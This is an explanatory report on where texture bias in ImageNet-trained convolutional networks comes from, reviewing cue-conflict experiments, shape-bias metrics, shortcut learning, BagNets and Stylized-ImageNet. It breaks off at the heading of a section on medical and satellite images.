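# Origins of texture bias in ImageNet-trained networks

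## What texture bias is and how it is measured

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to rely on surface pattern rather than outline when the two indicate different classes. The usual example is a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always call it a cat, while a typical convolutional neural network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet calls it an elephant. Since 2018 researchers have tried to work out whether this difference comes from the network's design, the way it learns, the photographs and labels it learns from, or partly from the unusual pictures used to test it.

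Texture here means a surface pattern that repeats or varies locally, such as fur or skin, regardless of the object's outline. Global shape is the outline and arrangement of the whole object, and local shape is the contours of its small parts, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. Texture and shape are not sharply separated. For example, a photograph filled with bottles works as a texture even though each bottle has a shape, and some of the test images described below depend on this.

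### ImageNet, convolutional networks and the standard recipe

ImageNet is a large set of photographs, each with one class label. Most research on texture bias uses the ImageNet-1K version, which has about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). Many of the classes are narrow. For example, tabby cats and Siamese cats have separate classes, with no general "cat" class, and many dog breeds have their own classes.

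A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter responds strongly wherever its local pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers respond to simple patterns like edges. Later filters combine those responses over wider and wider areas, and the final layer turns the result into 1,000 probabilities, one per class.

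The common account of how these networks recognize objects is that they combine edges into parts, such as wheels and car windows, and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis and cited scattered findings that fit it poorly. Networks could still classify images after scrambling destroyed the object's overall shape, and they did poorly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. Under the rival texture hypothesis, these networks rely more on surface pattern than on global shape.

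The filters start at random values, and training adjusts them. For each batch of images, the network computes its probabilities, and an optimization procedure then changes all the filters slightly to make the correct labels more probable. Training repeats this over many passes through the collection, commonly 90. On each pass, the training program crops each image to a random part, resizes that part to 224 by 224 pixels, and mirrors about half of the images left to right. Random cropping has its own section below. Such alterations are called data augmentation, and they help a network classify photographs that were not in its training set. In this report, the "standard recipe" means training with correct class labels as the target, random crops and horizontal flips.

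### The cue-conflict experiment

To decide between the two hypotheses, Geirhos and colleagues needed images in which shape and texture indicate different objects. They began with simpler tests, showing people and networks the same objects as black silhouettes and as edge drawings. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edges. This could be because they depend on texture, or because they were trained on photographs, not drawings, and might fail on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Images with conflicting cues partly avoid this ambiguity because they contain both a shape and a texture and look more like photographs.

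The experimenters started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday classes, and 48 photographs of textures, three for each class. The classes were five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For animals, the texture was a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. Airplanes and clocks have no such surface, so the texture photographs for manufactured objects usually showed many objects of the same kind. The experimenters replaced any photograph that one of their networks got wrong, so a later failure on an image combining an object and a texture could not come from an object or texture that the network did not recognize on its own.

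They then combined the photographs by neural style transfer, an algorithm that gradually adjusts an image until it has the layout of one picture and the surface statistics of another. They made five images for each pairing of 16 shape classes with 16 texture classes, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same class, such as a bicycle shape with bicycle texture, and the analysis excludes them. The other 1,200 are the cue-conflict images that most later work has reused.

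Ten people classified the full set. Each trial showed a small square to fix the gaze, then the image for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons in a grid. The noise was meant to cut short further processing in the visual system, since the networks make only a single pass from input to output. The instructions said that no answer was wrong and did not mention shape or texture.

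The experimenters showed the same images to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks output 1,000 fine classes, so the experimenters mapped the outputs to the 16 everyday ones, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example. For the untouched photograph of the cat, ResNet-50 ranked tabby cat first with 71.1%. For the cat with elephant skin, it gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan.

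The table shows what share of people's and networks' answers matched the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks favor texture, AlexNet only slightly, and none comes close to the human figure. The human result does not seem to depend on the wording of the task. Ten other people, told to go by shape, answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another ten, told to ignore shape and click on the texture, still showed a substantial preference for shape, which they apparently could not suppress.

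Geirhos and colleagues also tried a cruder way of putting shape and texture in conflict, by cutting a texture photograph to the silhouette of another object. People again went by shape, but the networks' bias towards texture was weaker. The researchers thought these images were harder to interpret because the two cues are less cleanly separated. Still, the result is an early sign that the size of the effect depends on how the test is built. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) later objected, among other things, that the transferred textures also carry color and pieces of local shape. A later section covers this dispute.

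### Shape match, texture match and shape bias

Three numbers describe a model's answers to the cue-conflict images. Shape match is the percentage of images that the model assigns to the shape class. Texture match is the percentage that it assigns to the texture class. Shape bias combines them:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape match}}{\text{shape match} + \text{texture match}}$$

A model with a shape bias below 50% counts as texture-biased, and one above 50% as shape-biased. Some papers also report texture bias separately. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), for instance, defines it as the same fraction with texture match in the numerator, so shape bias and texture bias always add up to 100%.

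*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4% for a ResNet-50 trained with the standard recipe. Dividing the shape match by the sum of the two (11.7 / 60.1) gives a shape bias of 19.5%. Out of 1,200 images, that is about 140 answers by shape and 580 by texture. The remaining 480 or so answers, about 40%, match neither cue (for example, if a cat with elephant skin is classified as "bear") and are excluded from the score.

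According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 favor texture over the conflicting shape on 70–80% of trials. That figure is about right if it counts only trials where the network's answer matched either the shape or the texture. Across all images, the ResNet-50 in the worked example chose the texture slightly less than half the time.

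The ratio can also change for reasons that have little to do with shape. Suppose some change in training cut that network's texture match from 48.4% to 11.7% and left its shape match unchanged. Its shape bias would rise from 19.5% to 50% because it had become worse at textures, even though it classified no more images by shape than before. Both percentages are therefore needed to judge whether a rise in shape bias means that a network has learned more about shape, and the sections below give both where the sources do.

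The term "shape bias" is older than the networks and comes from research on how children learn words. In the classic test, as *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) describes it, an experimenter shows a child an object, gives it a made-up name, and asks whether an object with the same shape or one with the same texture has the same name. Shape bias is the proportion of children who pick the object with the same shape. The child applies a new word to a new object and has only two options, whereas a network in the cue-conflict test sorts a strange picture into classes it already knows and can choose one that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A shape bias of 80% would therefore not mean the same thing for children and networks.

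### How to test for a cause

The 2018 experiment found a gap between people and networks on one set of images. Because the people and the networks differed in nearly every way, the experiment alone could not show which aspect of a network or its training caused the gap. To find a cause, researchers need to change one aspect, keep the rest fixed, train again, and measure again on the same images.

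Hermann and colleagues studied how widespread texture bias is among ImageNet-trained networks and tested its possible causes one after another. Their paper is the main source for several of the sections that follow. To study cropping, they trained four networks (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and the larger Inception-ResNet v2) under two cropping schemes. They tested other kinds of image augmentation on ResNet-50 only. They compared training objectives, the quantities that training optimizes, on AlexNet and ResNet-50. To study architecture, they trained 16 high-performing designs with the same settings and added a few unusual ones, including networks modeled on the primate visual system.

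The experimenters score every network in these comparisons the same way. Each network receives the whole cue-conflict image, even if it was trained on crops. The experimenters then add up its probabilities for all the ImageNet classes that belong to each of the 16 everyday classes, and take the class with the largest total as the network's answer. Other papers average the probabilities instead. Adding them favors everyday classes that cover many ImageNet classes, such as "dog".

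Holding the rest fixed matters a good deal because the score is sensitive to details that nobody set out to study. The AlexNet figure of 42.9% in the table above came from a version built with the software library Caffe. Geirhos and colleagues later tested a version from another library, PyTorch, and got 25.3%, while VGG-16 went from 17.2% to 9.2%. Ordinary ResNet-50 baselines also vary, from 19.5% to 23.2% within the paper by Hermann and colleagues, depending on the network variant and training settings. A difference of two or three points between separate papers therefore means very little, and even a large one may come from the software. Comparisons within one study, with a baseline trained the same way, are much more informative.

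Some candidate causes are also hard to change alone. The self-supervised method SimCLR, which trains a network without human labels, replaces the objective but also adds its own heavy image augmentation. Either change could explain a difference in score between a SimCLR network and a standard one. Hermann and colleagues therefore added a third network, trained on ordinary labels with SimCLR's augmentation.

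Random cropping is part of the standard training recipe, so if removing it lowers texture bias, cropping was contributing to the bias. Blurring the training images is not part of the recipe. If adding blur lowers texture bias, blur is a remedy, and the most one can conclude about origins is that ImageNet photographs lack some variation that would have pushed the network away from texture.

Texture bias could have several causes. Texture may be easier than shape for a convolutional network to learn. ImageNet's photographs and labels may make texture especially useful, for example because the network must distinguish dog breeds with similar outlines. Random crops may disrupt the global shape of objects while leaving their texture intact. The training images may vary too little in color, sharpness and noise, or may differ too much from what a developing child sees. Training to predict class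 labels may favor texture where another objective would not. The architecture, including convolution itself, may also favor texture regardless of the data.

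## Whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape

The simplest explanation of texture bias would be that convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape, whatever images they train on. This is plausible because a network can identify fur from one small patch, but its later layers must combine many patches to detect the outline of a cat. If this explanation is right, a network never trained on ImageNet should still learn textures faster than shapes.

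Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on images in which shape and texture conflict, whereas the cue-conflict test does not use such images for training. They trained one copy of each network on shape labels, so that a cat with elephant skin counted as "cat", and another on texture labels, so that the same image counted as "elephant". If texture is easier to learn, the copy trained on texture labels should reach a given accuracy with fewer images or fewer passes through them.

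### Three sets of conflicting images

Texture has no agreed definition, so the experimenters used three sets of images, each with a different kind of conflict between shape and texture. One set was the style-transfer images from the 2018 experiment.

Another set consisted of Navon figures, which David Navon introduced in the 1970s to study how people process the whole of a picture and its details. A Navon figure is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small Ts. The large letter served as the shape and the small letter as the texture. The experimenters paired each of the 26 letters with every other letter and drew each pairing at five positions, which gave 3,250 images. They tilted the images by up to 45 degrees.

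The remaining set came from ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as fog, motion blur or noise. The object's class served as the shape, and the kind of damage served as the texture. The experimenters made five versions of this set, each with 19 classes, 19 kinds of damage and 90,250 images.

Only the Navon figures allow a fair comparison of how easily networks learn texture and shape. A network may score lower on texture than on shape because texture is harder to learn or because the images contain less usable information about texture. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the best score that any learner could reach on each task. Nobody knows that score for the style-transfer images, where the algorithm may have spoiled some textures and outlines, or for the damaged photographs, where fog may hide the object. In a Navon figure, both labels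 are letters of the same alphabet, both are fully visible, and they differ only in scale.

Human performance does not help with the style-transfer images either. Hermann and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of people whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to go by texture, and found that these people named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This score does not show whether the textures are hard to recognize in these images or people are unable to ignore the shape. The images are also not independent of the networks under test, because the style-transfer algorithm uses features from a network trained on ImageNet.

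The Navon figures have weaknesses too. They look nothing like photographs, and a small T is itself a shape rather than a texture like fur. The figures therefore compare large patterns with small ones, which is similar to comparing shape with texture but not identical.

### What the networks learned

The experimenters trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 5%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, for 90 passes each, and repeated this on five splits of the data. The full training sets contained 716 style-transfer images, 2,875 Navon figures and 80,750 damaged photographs. They measured accuracy on images outside the training set. For the Navon shape task, these test images contained three small letters that never occurred in training, so a network could not succeed by memorizing combinations.

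Both networks could learn to classify by shape. On the Navon figures, both learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet also needed less data and fewer passes through it to learn shape. Hermann and colleagues concluded that texture bias seems to come from training on ImageNet and not from the inductive bias of convolutional networks (their preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well).

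A network could name the large letter in a Navon figure without using its overall shape, for instance from a distinctive fragment of its outline. The experimenters checked this with BagNet-17, a convolutional network that classifies an image from patches of 17 by 17 pixels and ignores how the patches are arranged. BagNet-17 learned texture better than shape on both the style-transfer images and the Navon figures. Small fragments were evidently a poor basis for the shape labels, so AlexNet and ResNet-50 probably combined information over larger areas. The control also limits the main result, because texture can be easier to learn if a network's design restricts it to small patches.

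### Learning a cue and preferring it

The experiment rules out that AlexNet and ResNet-50 are bad at learning shape, but it does not rule out a preference for texture. With shape labels, a network that relied on texture would have got most of its answers wrong, so training pushed it away from texture. Training on ImageNet does not do this, because most photographs of cats show both the outline and the fur, and a network can reduce its errors by using either. An inductive bias is a tendency to use one rather than the other when both would work, and Hermann and colleagues did not test for that in this experiment.

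In the same paper, the experimenters froze networks already trained on ImageNet and trained a simple readout on top to name either the shape or the texture of the style-transfer images. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the readout got 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures right. Using the corresponding layer of a ResNet-50, it got 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures right. That ResNet-50's own answers had a shape bias of only 25.9%, so its classifications made little use of the shape information in that layer.

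To measure preference directly, an experimenter has to make two cues predict the same label during training and then separate them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?* with a set of computer-drawn images called Trifeature. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colors, filled with one of ten textures. The textures are fine enough to tell apart from a square of 10 by 10 pixels. In one version of the training set, shape and texture matched perfectly, so every triangle might be striped and no other shape would be. In another, shape and color matched perfectly. Either feature in the matched pair therefore predicted the label equally well.

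After training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these sets, the researchers froze the networks and trained readouts to identify each feature. They trained the readouts on images in which the features varied independently, since otherwise a readout for shape could have used texture instead. In both networks, color was much easier to read out than shape when the two were paired, and shape was much easier to read out than texture. The harder feature in a pair was sometimes even harder to read out than it had been before training, even though it predicted the labels perfectly.

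A general preference for texture would have produced the opposite result. The ranking matched how easily readouts could identify each feature before training, when the filters still had random values. Readouts identified all three features better than chance, and color was the easiest, then shape, then texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that training tends to strengthen whichever useful feature is most accessible at the start.

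This result is limited evidence about ImageNet for two reasons. The Trifeature comparison measured which features were present inside the networks, not which one they used to classify images, and the readout results from ImageNet-trained networks show that these can differ. The ranking may also depend on how the images are drawn. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used a similar design with simpler shapes and textures and no random rotation. These changes probably made the task slightly easier but, according to the paper, are unlikely to alter the results much. Real fur and skin differ from drawn patterns in many more ways. The experiment therefore shows that convolutional networks do not favor texture in every dataset, but leaves open whether the textures in photographs are unusually accessible.

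### When the easier cue is the less reliable one

In real photographs, shape and texture are unlikely to be equally reliable, so Hermann and Lampinen also asked whether a network would favor an easier feature even when it was less reliable. They tested this with strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single layer can extract. The other half contained a hard feature, which depends on whether two of the digits differ and which a single layer cannot compute. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy feature from 50%, which is chance, to 100%.

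They trained a small five-layer network on 256 such strings and then tested it on strings in which only one of the features still carried information. When the easy feature was close to chance, the network used the hard one. But it relied more on the easy feature even when that feature was 80% reliable and the hard one was 90% reliable. The learning curves suggest why. When the easy feature was only 65% reliable, the network still learned it first, then used it less as it learned the hard one, but did not abandon it completely.

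On ImageNet, then, a network could end up using texture even if shape predicted the label better, provided that texture predicted it well enough and was easier to extract. It is not known whether texture is easier to extract, and experiments with strings of digits cannot settle the question.

### Hiding the label in a single pixel

The layered design of convolutional networks may instead favor shape, with ImageNet overriding that preference. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) tested this possibility in *Hiding a plane with a pixel* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and added a cue that had nothing to do with the object. In one experiment, the cue was black and white specks whose density depended on the class. In another, it was noise whose average brightness depended on the class. In a third, it was a single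 pixel whose position and color varied slightly around values typical of the class.

The researchers trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101 on these images and tested them with the correct cue, with the cue of a different class, and with no cue. With the correct cue, accuracy was nearly perfect. With the specks or pixel of another class, it fell to chance (10%) or below, because the networks often named the cue's class. With no cue, it fell close to chance, although ResNet-101 remained somewhat more accurate in the single-pixel experiment. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, but this did not stop them from relying on the cues. Networks trained from scratch behaved in much the same way.

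Further experiments with the pixel tested how easily a network would give up what it knew about objects:

- When only three of the ten classes had the pixel, VGG-16 learned the other seven from the photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. It still classified the three by the pixel alone.
- When VGG-16 first learned all ten classes without the pixel, it reached almost 90%. After more training with the pixel present, accuracy was 0% with the pixel of another class and near chance with none.
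- When the pixel appeared in only 90% of the training images, accuracy on images without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network that had never trained with the pixel. Even when it appeared in only 70% of them, accuracy did not fully recover.

These results are strong evidence against a built-in preference for shape but weaker evidence about texture, because the networks that relied on the added pixel ignored the fur and feathers in the photographs as well as the outlines. The pixel also predicted the label better than anything the networks had extracted from the objects. It allowed nearly perfect accuracy, compared with about 90% from the photographs alone, so any learner that aimed only to minimize errors would have used it. Malhotra and colleagues say that networks should learn shape when it is the most informative cue, and that they were testing whether networks prefer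 shape when other informative cues are present.

People appear to differ from networks in which features they learn. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, had people and networks learn new categories in an unfamiliar setting. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features were more informative. A person may therefore rely on shape where a network trained on the same data would rely on other features.

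Malhotra, Evans and Bowers made the network rely much less on the added cues by changing which features it could extract. They replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed filters that respond to edges of particular orientations and widths, a standard model of cells in the early visual cortex. With suitable widths, the specks and the pixel had almost no effect on the network's answers. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from around 95% to around 70%, partly because the modified network discarded color. The cues were as reliable as before, so reliability alone could not explain which cues the network used.

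### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) names the two properties that these experiments mix. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature, and it covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity justifies. The paper calls the more predictive feature the core feature and the more available one the shortcut.

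To vary the two properties separately, the researchers generated artificial data with a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two numbers, $z_c$ for the core feature and $z_s$ for the shortcut. The sign of each number is a clue to the label, and its predictivity is the probability that the clue is right:

$$\rho_i = \Pr(y = \text{sign}(z_i))$$

The network does not receive the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values, $x$, which mixes them:

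$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity.

Some use of a shortcut can be sensible, because two imperfect clues together may be better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier, so a score of zero means the network relies on the shortcut by the optimal amount.

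When two features were both 90% predictive, an eight-layer network favored the more available one. If a feature was available enough, the network favored it even when it was less predictive than the other. This shortcut bias was larger in deeper networks and in networks with a nonlinear step between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

The paper also derives the effect mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A purely linear network has no bias towards the more available feature. A ReLU network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

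$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the feature in the input (the same quantity as $\alpha_i$ above) and $\mu_i$ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For a predictivity of 90%, $\mu$ is about 1.28, and for 85% it is about 1.04. By this rule, the less predictive feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation assumes that the examples of each class vary little and uses an approximation of the ReLU network, so the figure is only a rough guide. The rule gives the direction of the preference and not its size, and it does not cover convolution.

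### Is texture more available in photographs?

The researchers suspected that texture and background are highly available because they occupy many pixels. To test this, they trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square. The color of each figure was a clue to the label. When the two clues were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times its original area, the network was biased towards it even if its color was the less predictive clue.

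Applying this result for a large circle to elephant skin is an analogy, since both clues in the experiment were colors and the network did not have to recognize any texture or outline. Area also cannot be the only factor, because color and texture filled the same object in the Trifeature images, yet color was the most accessible feature and texture the least.

Evidence from photographs comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task was to tell water birds from land birds, and the type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 made far more mistakes on birds with the wrong background than the statistically best classifier would have. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues then altered the images without changing how well the background predicted the label. The network relied more on the bird when the bird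 was larger or when the background was partly missing, gray, or filtered to remove fine detail. They found similar effects in a readout on a frozen ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

Of these results, the one for fine detail is the most relevant to texture, because much of the difference between surfaces is in their fine detail. But the competing cues were bird and background, and a bird has both a shape and a texture. None of the three studies of preference made an object's outline compete with its own surface in photographs while controlling how predictive each was.

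That experiment would be hard to do on ImageNet, where experimenters don't control how well shape or texture predicts the class. Predictivity and availability may not be fully separable in any case. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut matched the correct label and found that the shortcut's availability was higher when the match was closer. If the same holds for photographs, a texture that reliably indicates the class would also become easier for the network to learn, and texture would seem easy to learn partly because of the images and labels.

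## What the images and labels of ImageNet reward

A network could come to depend on texture because texture predicts ImageNet's labels well, even if shape is just as easy to learn. How well texture predicts the labels depends partly on the photographs, which have to show surfaces typical of each class, and partly on the labels themselves, since some classes differ mainly in their surfaces.

### Classifying photographs from small patches

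Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how accurately a network can classify ImageNet without using an object's overall shape. They built the BagNets, which include the previous section's BagNet-17, by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. A 1-by-1 filter ignores neighboring positions, so each of the network's final features depends on only a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The largest square covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image.

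A BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over all the patches:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} s_c(p)$$

Here $s_c(p)$ is the score of patch $p$ for class $c$, and $N$ is the number of patches. The network predicts the class with the highest average score. Rearranging the patches doesn't change the average. An image of five loose wheels would give the network more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

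BagNets are still fairly accurate. Geirhos and colleagues report that the correct class was among the network's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for 70.0% of images with 9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 17-pixel version roughly matches AlexNet. Larger areas help, since the 33-pixel BagNet makes nearly twice as many errors as ResNet-50, but most ImageNet photographs can be classified without them.

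Brendel and Bethge concluded that local features are enough for ImageNet. This is a weaker claim than saying texture is enough, because a small patch can also contain local shape. The patches with the most evidence for each class included beaks for flamingos and lettering for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, the best patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs are holding up the fish. None of these is a texture in the sense of fur or skin. BagNets therefore show that ImageNet does not require global shape, but they do not show how much of the local information is texture.

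### Whether ordinary networks work like BagNets

Ordinary networks can combine information from the whole image, and the success of BagNets does not show that they don't. To test whether VGG-16 does so, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves the statistics of their local features. Many of the scrambled images are hard for people to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. However, the algorithm uses features from inside a network of this kind, so it may preserve exactly the information VGG-16 uses. It does not work for ResNets, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say are not fully understood.

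They also masked parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking several distant parts together is exactly the sum of the effects of masking each alone. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated further from this sum, so they combine distant parts to a greater extent. A bag of patches therefore approximates VGG-16 well and ResNet-50 less well, although both networks have a strong texture bias on the cue-conflict images.

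### Removing the link between texture and label

If networks prefer texture because it predicts the labels, the preference should weaken when texture stops predicting them. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with every photograph repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The labels stayed the same and most outlines survived, but texture no longer indicated the class.

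They trained ResNet-50 on these images without changing its architecture. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They also trained BagNets on the new images to check whether local features could still identify the class:

| Top-5 accuracy | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
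| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restricting a network to small patches lowers its accuracy far more on the stylized images than on ordinary photographs, so the unrestricted ResNet-50 must be using larger areas there. The same ResNet-50 reached 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs without having trained on them, slightly better than a 17-pixel BagNet that had. A network can therefore do fairly well on ordinary ImageNet using either small patches or the features that survive stylization, so training on it does not force a network to rely on shape.

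This experiment is the clearest evidence that the training images can reverse the preference for texture. But both the training images and the cue-conflict test images come from style transfer, so the network may have learned to ignore that kind of alteration in particular. The experimenters used a different algorithm for each set to reduce this risk. Also, no real photograph collection has random textures. The experiment shows what happens when texture becomes useless, but not whether ImageNet makes texture more useful than other photograph collections do.

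### Dog breeds and other narrow classes

ImageNet's labels may be one reason texture is so useful. Hermann and colleagues point out that many classes are dog breeds, so a network has to use texture to distinguish animals of similar shape. A network that only had to classify these images as "dog" would need the texture of the coat less. The researchers offered this explanation as a hypothesis and tested it by training networks without class labels (see the section on training objectives).

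The argument from dog breeds is incomplete, because the cue-conflict test counts every breed as "dog", and many of its other classes, such as cars and bottles, have very different outlines. Dog breeds could explain the result only if the texture features that a network learns for telling terriers apart also influenced its other decisions. This is possible, because all the classes share the same filters, but it would need separate evidence.

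In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence that texture matters more for narrow classes. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and different features for different images. To discourage the use of texture, they also trained the network to produce different features for a photograph and a version of it that kept its local patterns but lost its overall arrangement. They made some of these versions by synthesizing a texture from two patches of the photograph, and others by tiling randomly chosen patches. A parameter, $\alpha$, set how strongly training penalized similar features for a photograph and its disrupted version.

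One experiment used tiled patches and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. Without the penalty on local patterns, the network correctly classified 77.9% of ordinary photographs and 28.2% of sketches. With $\alpha = 2$, these figures rose to 79.4% and 31.8%. With $\alpha = 3$, accuracy on sketches rose further to 34.0%, but accuracy on photographs fell to 75.6%, lower than without the penalty. A moderate penalty therefore helped on ImageNet, but too strong a penalty removed information needed to predict the labels.

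Ge and colleagues also found that reliance on texture helped more with fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, than with coarse ones. Texture was especially important for some individual classes, including dishrags and plaques. These results concern which features help a network with different classification tasks, and they do not show that training on narrow labels causes texture bias.

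*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert and colleagues, contains a related analysis of all 1,000 classes. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much of a ResNet-50's accuracy remained. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges. On average, a class kept 62% of its accuracy. The classes that depended unusually heavily on texture included the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a rattlesnake, the American alligator, the stingray and the bath towel. The bath towel, like dishrags and plaques, suggests that texture is useful for more than telling similar animals apart.

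The same paper allows a rough comparison between narrow and broad labels. When the researchers sorted a ResNet-50's answers into 16 everyday classes, it kept about 80% of its accuracy after similar smoothing, compared with the 62% average for the 1,000 original classes. This is consistent with fine detail mattering more for narrow distinctions, but the photographs also differed. For the 16-class test, the researchers mostly chose images that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, which may survive smoothing better.

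A direct test would be to train two copies of one network on the same photographs, one with the original labels and one with all the breeds merged into "dog", and compare their shape bias. None of these studies did that. The evidence supports the claim that narrow labels make texture more useful, but how much they contribute to texture bias has not been measured.

### How closely textures go with classes

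The studies so far altered photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried instead to measure how textures and classes go together in unaltered ones. They began with 362,880 synthetic images of 56 textures, such as "striped", "hairy" and "grid", and recorded how ImageNet-trained networks classified them. From these answers they calculated a texture association value for each texture $i$ and each ImageNet class $j$:

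$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1 - TH_i)\;PO_{ij}\,(1 - OH_j)$$

$PT_{ij}$ is the share of images of texture $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$. $PO_{ij}$ is the share of texture images assigned to class $j$ that have texture $i$. The entropy $TH_i$ measures how widely the images of texture $i$ are spread over the classes, and the entropy $OH_j$ measures how widely the images assigned to class $j$ are spread over the textures. The value is high when the network assigns most images of a texture to one class and few images of other textures to that class.

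Many of the strongest pairs make intuitive sense, such as grids with window screens and waffled surfaces with waffle irons. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of the texture images, or about 7%, with nearly complete confidence, although none of them showed an object. Texture alone can therefore be enough for a confident classification, at least for some textures and classes.

Hoak and colleagues assigned a texture to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which the networks had not trained on. They compared the network's output for each photograph with its typical output for each of the 56 textures and chose the closest match. They then identified the most common texture in each class. By this method, the photographs in a class contained an average of only 3.4 different textures for ResNet-50. Across the networks they tested, accuracy was up to about 66 percentage points higher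 on photographs with the most common texture of their class than on the others.

Much of that difference may come from the method. If a network mistakes a zebra for a window screen, its output will resemble its output for grids, so the method will probably record a grid texture whatever the zebra's coat looks like. Misclassified photographs therefore tend to be counted as having an unusual texture, and accuracy on such photographs would be low even if texture had caused none of the mistakes. The same problem affects their finding about ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because networks confidently misclassify them. More than 90% of these lacked the usual texture of their true class, but the researchers again inferred the texture from the wrong answers.

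The researchers compared their method with human judgment. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose the best match from four textures. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The method therefore detects some real textures, but the size of the accuracy difference is not a reliable measure of how well texture predicts ImageNet's labels. A reliable measure would require texture labels made without the network under test.

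### The same network on medical and satellite images

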